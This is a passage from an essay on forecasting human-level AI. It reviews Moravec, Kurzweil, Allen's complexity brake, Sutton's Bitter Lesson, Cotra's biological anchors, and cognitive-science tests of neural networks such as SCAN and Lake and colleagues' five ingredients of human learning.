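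Moravec was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, performs roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to Moravec's figure for the brain of 100 trillion instructions per second (the units differ slightly). The card alone is not enough for human-level AI, and Moravec had anticipated part of the reason. He expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own and then copy the results into each robot. Even that figure was too low. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model, which would have taken more than six years on a computer 1,000 times as fast as Moravec's figure for the brain.

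Faster hardware may also improve performance less than its growth curve suggests. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plotted the ratings of chess programs over more than 30 years. Computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings rose in a straight line. Those steady gains were enough to overtake the world champion, whose rating was known. Human intelligence as a whole has no such rating, so a forecaster who extends the hardware curve still does not know how far it must rise for machines to match people.

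### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built machines for reading print and recognising speech, applied the same reasoning to technology in general. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. But he argues that each technology builds on earlier ones, so when one curve flattens, a steeper one takes over and the whole series keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the *law of accelerating returns*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He put the Singularity, his term for the merging of human and machine intelligence, in 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel.

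Kurzweil knew that hardware would not be enough, and he expected brain research to guide much of the software. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) quotes his prediction that within two decades people would have reverse-engineered the brain well enough to understand its basic principles. Myers objected that Kurzweil's only basis for naming any date was a vague appeal to exponential growth. The objection is fair because understanding of the brain, unlike chip prices, has no unit of measurement, so no one can plot its past growth and project it forward.

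### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, had funded a brain science institute in Seattle. In October 2011 he and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil with *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in the magazine *Technology Review*. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. Their main premise was that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". They argued that faster computers would only run existing programs faster.

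Allen and Greaves then argued that this understanding would come slowly. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the *complexity brake*. They added that important discoveries come irregularly and sometimes force researchers to reopen questions they thought settled, so knowledge of the brain does not grow as regularly as transistor counts do. A passage in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* gives some support. Data about the brain were growing exponentially, but basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel posed in 1962 were still open 50 years later.

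Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain would not avoid the need to understand it. In an analogy reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also have to know how the parts work together. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. That is possible in principle, but a scan records a brain's state at a single moment. To simulate the brain from it, someone has to know how each kind of part behaves, though not why the whole brain thinks.

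AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an outline of the article by a group that studies AI forecasts, shows that the argument depends on closing three routes. Engineers could work from a detailed theory of the brain, copy brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. If *T* stands for the time each route takes, then

wait = the smallest of *T*(theory), *T*(copy) and *T*(scratch)

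Allen and Greaves therefore had to show that all three approaches were slow, and their knowledge of brain science bore mainly on theory and copying. They claimed that AI research, which tries to create intelligence from scratch, was far from its goal, was not improving exponentially and was subject to the same brake. AI Impacts found too little support for these claims to judge them. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, a forecaster needs some measure of both the speed and the distance before concluding that nobody will reach the goal by 2045.

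### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of his reply. Allen had complained that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and that such trends hold only "until they don't". Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, since the behaviour of a gas as a whole is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He granted that particular methods reach their limits, but said that as engineers approached the limit on shrinking vacuum tubes, they looked for a replacement and found the transistor. The analogy with gases is poor, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from that of its molecules, and Kurzweil had no comparable derivation for technology.

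Kurzweil also disputed Allen's claim that every structure in the brain is unique. He argued that this was impossible, because the design would then take hundreds of trillions of bytes, whereas the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. He concluded that the brain's 100 trillion connections must come from repeating a much smaller set of patterns, with experience supplying the rest, and added that AI systems can learn from experience too.

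The argument does suggest that the starting design of a learning brain is much simpler than the adult brain. But a short description can still be hard to work out, especially when it takes effect through the chemistry of growing cells. The brain may also have less repetition than Kurzweil thought. The same *Scientific American* passage points out that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, not billions of identical ones.

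Kurzweil also remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. He wanted brain research to speed up the work, whereas Allen claimed the work could not succeed without it. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, also claimed less than Allen, writing that understanding human intelligence would be "extraordinarily useful" for making human-like intelligence. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggested that people might succeed in practice first and construct the theory afterwards. Steam power developed in that order, with Thomas Newcomen's engines pumping water out of mines a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824.

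### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) went further than Kurzweil, arguing that researchers' attempts to build their understanding of thought into AI systems had held the field back in the long run.

Sutton's explanation starts with the falling price of computing. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which makes adding human knowledge of the task the obvious way to improve a program. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available. The program is often too complicated to benefit from it, and the researchers have spent their time on adding knowledge instead of on general methods. Sutton names two methods, *search* and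 *learning*, that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

He gives four examples.

- *Chess.* Most researchers tried to use people's understanding of the game. When Deep Blue won by massive search instead, according to Sutton, they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play.
- *Go.* Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game. Success came about 20 years after chess, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
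- *Speech recognition.* In a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.
- *Vision.* Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that people had chosen. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

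Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers build knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and pleases them, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He concludes that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space or objects, are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover such things for itself.

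Go is stronger evidence for Sutton's argument than he suggests. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Chess supports the argument less clearly, because grandmasters had helped to tune Deep Blue's scoring formula.

If Sutton is right, Allen's premise is wrong, because engineers can leave the complexity of the mind for machines to learn. However, Sutton's pattern doesn't predict when machines will succeed. General methods took 20 years longer to win at Go than at chess, and he had no rule for predicting the gap. His examples also involve results that are easy to check. A chess program can play itself millions of times with a clear result each time, and speech researchers can check a transcript. The economist Brad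 DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing power and general methods keep winning but asks how far the set of problems that suit them extends. Running a company or raising a child offers far fewer trials and much less agreement about what counts as success.

### What people still build in

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning had only moved human ingenuity elsewhere. The networks that label photographs use *convolution*, which applies the same small detector at every position in the image, so they do not have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner is still a cat in the right. People built that in, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it would take vastly more resources. People also designed each network and assembled the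 training images. He pointed out that learning systems need far more examples than a child and far more power than a brain, and that the growth in computing on which Sutton relied was slowing. He thought a fair comparison had to count all the resources a solution requires.

A Google paper published a year later bears on the point about convolution. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, a type of network first designed for translation that has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. The results support both Brooks's point that built-in knowledge saves data and Sutton's that enough data can replace it. A forecaster therefore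 needs to know whether enough data exist.

Language models fit Sutton's lesson in using a general method with enormous amounts of computing. But their training text is full of human discoveries, explanations and arguments, and companies then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Robert Wright, a writer on evolution, compared training to natural selection, since both keep changes to the connections between neurons that improve performance, although the mathematics of training finds useful changes more efficiently than random mutation does. In his view, training recovers from human language some of the structure that evolution built into human brains. If so, engineers did not have to understand the mind to build language models because they had a huge record of what minds produce, written over thousands of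 years. They may find it harder to do without that understanding for abilities that leave fewer written traces, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

Neural networks themselves owe a good deal to psychology. Frank Rosenblatt, who described an early learning network called the perceptron in 1958, was a psychologist and published it in a psychology journal. In 1986 two more psychologists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, brought out *Parallel Distributed Processing* with a group of colleagues. They proposed that what people know lies in the strengths of connections between many simple units, rather than in explicit rules. The same year Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how a network with several layers could learn such strengths by *backpropagation*. The network produces an output, and the program measures the error *E*, the squared difference between that output and the correct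 one. Working backwards through the layers, it calculates how much *E* would change if each connection strength *w* changed slightly, and adjusts every strength in the direction that reduces the error:

change in *w* = −ε × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. In one demonstration they trained a network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", it had to name the relative. They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it could then work out the other four. Some of its inner units had come to represent a person's nationality and generation, although nobody had given it either. Developers train language models by the same procedure, with the next piece of text in place of the relative.

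This does not show that AI needed a theory of the mind. Engineers and mathematicians had found versions of backpropagation earlier. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had turned to neuroscience, objected in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to learn that way. Engineers working on translation developed the transformer. Psychologists contributed an idea about learning that was useful whether or not it was true of people.

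Sutton's career fits this account. His first degree was in psychology, and he and Andrew Barto developed reinforcement learning partly from models of how animals learn to expect food after a signal. Their learner corrects a prediction *V* by comparing it with the reward that arrives and the next prediction:

error = reward + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembled this error. None of this contradicts *The Bitter Lesson*, which warns against building in what minds know and allows ideas about how they learn. It does contradict a common reading of the essay, that AI researchers have nothing to gain from psychology.

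### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many engineers had cited *The Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling up language models, so Sutton surprised some of them in September 2025 when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought such models were a dead end. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He also argued that they have no goal of their own by which to tell a good action from a bad one, and that they do not keep learning from experience while in use. He granted that they use massive computation, but said they also depend on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

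Patel suggested that imitating people might be a good starting point for learning from experience. Companies already train language models by reinforcement on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so Sutton's description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. In an essay soon afterwards, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that animals do not start from nothing either, because evolution equips them before birth, and that training on text is a crude substitute for evolution.

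In the interview, Sutton also said that if we understood a squirrel we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top. A psychologist who studies animals is better placed than most engineers to assess this claim about the mind. Sutton needed the claim to say how far language models still had to go.

### Building a mind and measuring the distance to one

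*The Bitter Lesson* is about how to build intelligent systems. Someone can accept its whole argument and still need knowledge of the mind to judge how close a system has come to human intelligence. The designers of the first aeroplanes did not need a full theory of bird flight. But to judge whether their machines had matched birds, they would have had to know that birds also land on branches, find their own fuel and repair their own wings. An engineer who considered only flight would have overestimated how close the machines had come.

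Sutton's argument suggests that *r*, the pace in the formula (*N* − *m*) / *r*, depends more on computing power and data than on discoveries in psychology. It does not establish how many abilities there are or which ones machines already have. Sutton could answer that if the contents of minds are endlessly complex, nobody will ever complete the list. But examiners can find out whether a student knows a subject without a complete theory of it, as long as they have a good sample of questions and ways to detect bluffing, and psychologists can supply both for tests of machines.

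The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a debate about scaling with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, doubted that machines were worth comparing with human intelligence. He called it "a dubious benchmark for artificial systems", because natural selection gave people many conflicting goals that no engineer would want to copy. He expected better and better gadgets, but no AGI. His view is reasonable as advice to engineers, but employers and governments still need someone to measure machines against people. They want to know when machines will be able to do what people do, whether or not anyone builds them to resemble people.

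### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how far AI had to go using brain science, and how fast it was getting there using trends in machine learning. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated when someone would be able to afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level AI, though a machine that could do most people's work would probably be transformative.

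Moravec had estimated the computing needed to run a brain-sized program. Cotra estimated the computing needed to *train* one, using six comparisons with biology that she called anchors. The simplest starts from a figure of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, ten times Moravec's. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

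At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimates between these extremes assumed neural networks of roughly brain-like size and used machine-learning results to estimate how much training they would need. The amount of training depends on the *horizon*, the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. A guess at the next word can be checked at once, but a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail.

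| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Cotra's weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
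| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. Then she projected how fast chips would become cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. In simplified form,

wait in years = log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀) / *g*

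where *C* is the computing required, *C*₀ the most that anyone can afford today and *g* the number of factors of ten gained each year from all three trends. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *g* is 0.25, or a tenfold gain every four years. If the task needs a million times today's maximum, the wait is 6 / 0.25, or 24 years. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, so choosing one instead of the other moves the date by 68 years. Cotra's weights therefore matter at least as much as her trends, and they were her own judgement.

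In 2020 her median forecast was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She had come to think that a model trained mainly on short tasks might be enough, and that AI which automated AI research would be transformative sooner than she had assumed. She had also seen deep learning continue to improve with scale. Her reasons came from machine learning and from reconsidering what AI would have to do to be transformative, not from any discovery about the brain. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central estimates of AGI from models based on computing trends now fall in the 2030s.

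Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole method in 2021. He argued that machines and brains use computing so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs, and he cited Moravec's earlier forecasts as a warning. Cotra partly concedes the point by giving such a wide range. Still, she stated each assumption and gave it a number, so when language models did well after training on short tasks, she could see which of her weights to change. Allen gave no number for his complexity brake that he could have revised in light of new evidence. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test forecasting models like Cotra's as severely as they would a climate model, and suggest that forecasters bring in cognitive scientists, economists and historians of technology to challenge shared assumptions.

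### Allen's premise after the language models

Between 2020 and 2026, companies built programs that converse, translate, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Mounk remarks that if engineers had waited to understand the brain, they could not yet have made even ChatGPT 3.5. He and Wright contrast the companies' approach with the plan of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which was to describe features of thought precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. The engineers built working networks first, and researchers are now examining those networks to find out how they work. They have discovered, for example, that networks trained only to predict text form internal representations of what words mean, as Wright points out.

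Nobody has built the software that Allen and Greaves wrote could "spark the singularity", so strictly speaking, neither their premise nor their forecast that the Singularity will not happen by 2045 has been disproved. But they expected the software to be late for a general reason, that intelligence is too complicated to create without first understanding it. By that reasoning, the programs of the past six years should have been late too. Allen and Greaves were wrong about creating something from scratch, the route they examined least.

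Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 2011, but nobody has reverse-engineered the brain, which he expected to help. That should limit the credit he gets. If a forecaster is nearly right about the date but wrong about an important part of how it will happen, he may have judged the general speed of technology well or been lucky, and we cannot tell which from one case.

A defender of Allen can rely on a narrower premise, that some part of human intelligence is beyond any system that learns from data and that engineers will need a theory of cognition to supply it. The slow progress of brain science is not evidence for this premise. To support it, the defender has to name the part and explain why more data and computing will not produce it.

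## Limits that cognitive scientists predicted for neural networks, and how they were tested

*Systematicity* is the best-known candidate for a part of human intelligence that machines cannot learn from data. People who understand "John loves Mary", for example, also understand "Mary loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that systematicity was a serious problem for *connectionism*, the theory that the mind is a neural network of the kind Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed two years earlier.

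Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes their principle that the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts "together with its constituent structure". A mind with symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. They called this system of symbols a *language of thought*. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees the same result. Someone could train a network to handle both sentences, but could just as easily train one to handle only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why human minds can always form both thoughts.

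As *Systematicity redux* explains, Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for connectionists. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of neurons, they have described how the brain implements that language and have no rival theory to offer. People often overstate this conclusion as a claim that no network is systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn cannot have meant that, since the brain is a network of neurons. Neither side of the dilemma limits what engineers can build. The argument yields a forecast only if one adds that networks trained in the usual way will fail at tasks that require systematicity, or will need impractical amounts of data.

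### The SCAN tests

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested that extra premise in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Brenden Lake is a psychologist at New York University, and Marco Baroni is a linguist who was then at Facebook's AI laboratory. They invented a miniature language called SCAN, with 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. A network had to translate each command into the right actions.

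In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the second half is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The correct answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. Anyone who knows these rules and learns a new verb, such as "skip", can immediately work out "skip opposite left".

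Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation. They varied how the test commands differed from the training commands.

| How the test differed from training | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Test commands were a random fifth of the total | 99.8% |
| Test commands needed 24 to 48 actions, training commands at most 22 | 20.8% |
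| "Turn left" appeared in training only on its own | 90.3% |
| "Jump" appeared in training only on its own | 1.2% |

The difference between the last two rows shows that the networks relied on training examples that used an action in many commands. The action of turning left had appeared in many other commands, such as "walk left", but the jumping action had appeared only in answer to the single word "jump". Inside the network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while that of "jump" resembled no other. Even the successes were peculiar, since one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

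Lake and Baroni accepted that the networks might have had no way to tell from the training data that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added some examples of "jump" in longer commands to the training data. With eight examples, the score rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas someone who had grasped a rule would apply it everywhere at once. Lake and Baroni suggested that this might help to explain why neural networks need so much data.

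Follow-up studies mostly confirmed the finding. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the problem of the unfamiliar verb by testing new combinations of words that the network already knew well, and the network still failed to learn the rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but their mistakes followed no pattern, so they had not fully learned any rule. However, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN did not always measure what its designers intended. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and models that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other.

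### Practice at combining words

Six years after the first SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer could pass the "jump" test if they trained it differently. Networks are usually trained on one language in which every word has a fixed meaning. Lake and Baroni trained theirs on 100,000 miniature languages. In each one, it saw some worked examples and then had to interpret new instructions. Because the meanings changed from one language to the next, it could not succeed by memorising them and had to get better at working out meanings from examples and combining them. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

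They then compared the network with 25 people on an invented language for describing coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" tripled the previous circle, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle, then a red one. The participants had to infer these rules from 14 examples.

| Result | People | Network |
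|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the rules exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one circle, as if no word were a rule | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The similarity in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had put human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. When their best network gave its most probable answer instead of sampling from several, it got everything right. Fodor and Pylyshyn had relied on thought experiments, but when real people were given an unfamiliar language, they broke its rules about a fifth of the time.

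On SCAN itself, the new training cut the error rate for "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network got all the longer action sequences wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in COGS, a similar test that asks for the logical meaning of English sentences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works only when a new task resembles the practice tasks. They added that no child learns language by practising on thousands of artificial grammars.

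Fodor, who died in 2017, could have replied that the network's systematicity came from the people who chose its 100,000 languages, and that its design did not guarantee it. That seems a fair defence of the 1988 argument as a claim about the mind, but not of using the argument to predict what engineers could make a network do.

### Five ingredients and a video game

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2016) gave a broader list of limits. The four researchers, who all study the mind with computer models, identified five ingredients of human learning that the neural networks of the time mostly lacked. A psychology journal published the paper in 2017 with replies from other researchers.

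- *Intuitive physics.* By two months of age, infants expect objects to keep existing, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other.
- *Intuitive psychology.* Infants expect people to have goals and pursue them efficiently. A child who sees an expert player avoid the birds in a video game can tell that the birds are dangerous without touching one.
- *Causal models.* People explain what they see by imagining what produced it, which lets them answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. The paper contrasts this with recognising patterns in order to make predictions.
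- *Compositionality.* People build new ideas out of old parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle understands it as wheels, a platform and handlebars.
- *Learning to learn.* Experience with earlier tasks makes later ones quicker.

The main example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned games from the pixels and the score, had matched or beaten people on 29 of 49 Atari games but did badly on this one. It played for 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96% of the human score, but one of them was still below 3.5% after two hours, according to its published learning curve. Ullman and Tenenbaum also tried the game themselves.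 Each watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes, played for at most 20 minutes, and matched or beat the professional's average, though two scientists who study the game are not a representative sample.

A reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to a new game, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people learn quickly because they never start from nothing. They also made an argument that does not depend on hours of practice. A person who can play Frostbite can also try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by a small margin. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

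They doubted that ordinary training could produce the ingredients, though they did not claim that these were innate or that engineers had to program them in. Adjusting the connections in a fixed design, they wrote, "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". This claim, which included no date, bears more directly on scaling than any other in the paper.

### DeepMind's answer

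Nineteen DeepMind researchers, including co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They accepted all the ingredients but disagreed about where a machine should get them. They wanted machines to learn their own models of the world, with as little hand-design as possible.

Botvinick and colleagues' best argument was that Lake and colleagues had chosen examples, physics and psychology, in which designers can copy from an established science. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Botvinick and colleagues also questioned the achievements of a program by Lake and two colleagues that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example, because its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes. Critics had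 faulted neural networks for needing a lot of earlier training to do the same task. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the designers had drawn on a lifetime of experience with writing, which amounts to earlier training too. They still accepted general built-in assumptions such as convolution, so their position was milder than Sutton's two years later.

Both approaches later produced programs that learned quickly. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues, including Gershman and Tenenbaum, described a program with built-in concepts of objects, agents and goals. It learned 90 simple video games about as quickly as people do. The same year, EfficientZero, a neural network that learned its own model of each game, slightly outscored people on the typical Atari game after two hours of play. But it scored only about 300 points on Frostbite, compared with the professional's 4,335.

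Language models, which changed the field, used neither approach. They acquired much of their knowledge of objects, people and causes from text, by gradually adjusting connections, which Lake and colleagues had doubted would be enough. DeepMind's researchers were closer to the truth about whether machines could learn such knowledge, but the machines learned it largely from human descriptions of the world, and so less independently than DeepMind had in mind.

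### How the five limits have held up

By 2026 none of the five limits stood as firmly as it had in 2017, though the evidence is uneven.

Neural networks have partly overcome the limit predicted for intuitive physics. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, distinguished possible from impossible events 98% of the time on a test based on experiments with infants. Nobody had programmed in the idea that objects persist. Versions trained on only a week of video also did better than chance. Four months later, Meta researchers released a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which people were almost perfect and most models were near chance.

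*Intuitive psychology.* Neural networks have partly overcome this limit, but their progress is hard to measure. In 2023 Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could say what someone would wrongly expect to find in a mislabelled bag, but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. The following year Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 equalled or exceeded people at recognising false beliefs and hints, though it struggled to identify social blunders. How well such scores measure human-like understanding depends on the answer keys. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social understanding and common sense, including two on other people's beliefs. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would answer differently from many of the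 people it was supposed to resemble.

Neural networks have partly overcome their predicted difficulty with causal models. Language models can explain most familiar causes because their training text describes them. Discovering a cause from raw observations is harder. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to report the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The network showed the gap between predicting and explaining that Lake and colleagues described, but it was far smaller than a commercial language model.

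Neural networks have overcome the predicted limit on compositionality for new combinations, and partly overcome it for long ones. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples that showed how to break SCAN commands into simpler ones. The model scored at least 99% on every version of the test, including the one with longer sequences. But the researchers had worked out how to divide up the problem, which was part of the difficulty. In 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that models trained to reason step by step could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but failed completely once there were too many discs. Critics replied that the largest puzzles needed more moves than the models had room to write out, and that the models could write a short program to solve them.

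Neural networks have partly overcome the predicted limit on learning to learn, or meta-learning. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that meta-learning supplies inductive biases that deep learning otherwise lacks. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained this way could infer rules from a few examples and combine them in cases it had not seen. Large language models also pick up tasks from examples in their instructions, and in 2026 the leading ones improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. But learning from examples in the instructions usually leaves a model's connections unchanged, so the new skill is gone in the next conversation unless someone saves the examples or retrains the model.

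### A child's words and a model's words

One limit that runs through the whole list still stands, which is how much data networks need. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a language model it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so

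36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words
27 trillion / 100 million = 270,000

The model had at least 270,000 times as many words as the child. A child who heard seven million words a year, a generous figure, would need nearly four million years to hear all of the model's words.

The comparison is unfair in both directions. A child also sees, touches and takes part in conversations, and has a brain shaped by evolution. The model learns far more than a 13-year-old knows, including law, medicine, programming and more than a hundred languages. Learning grammar alone takes much less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best entries trained on 100 million words or fewer and outscored some models trained on trillions, on tests chiefly of grammar and sentence understanding. The next year, Vong and colleagues, including Lake, trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera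 on one child's head, and it learned to match many words to the objects they name. These results suggest that the gap is smaller for basic language than the raw ratio implies, but they do not show how a model could gain its wider knowledge from so little text.

Whether the gap should affect a forecast depends on which kind of AI the forecast is about. Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* AI, which is at least as accurate as people, from *human-like* AI, which also resembles them in its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. A machine that needs four million years' worth of words does not learn as a person does, but it can still match people's performance. Its developers pay for the training once and can then run as many copies as they like, whereas every human doctor has to go through medical school. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Qwen3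 on about 120 times as many. Models became far more capable between the two, even though the amount of text they were trained on moved further from what a child hears. Lake and colleagues had said that their article had little to do with AI research that does not try to imitate people.

Inefficient learning could still delay human-level AI where data are scarce. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, only about eight times what Qwen3 used. Companies can generate more practice material for mathematics and programming, but this will be harder for work such as running a particular hospital or repairing an old building, where few people record what they do. If the definition of human-level AI includes learning a new job as quickly as a new employee would, learning efficiency is one of the abilities in *N*, and machines will have to match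 humans on it.

Psychologists still compare machines with children. In July 2026 the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik published *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, which uses stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child to explain what machines still lack. Such differences bear on what it would mean to match human intelligence, rather than on how soon machines will do so.

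### A forecast of no AGI by 2043

A 2022 essay did try to derive a date from these premises. Written for a prize offered by the philanthropic Future Fund, it put the chance of AGI by 2043 close to zero, compared with the fund's earlier estimate of 20%.

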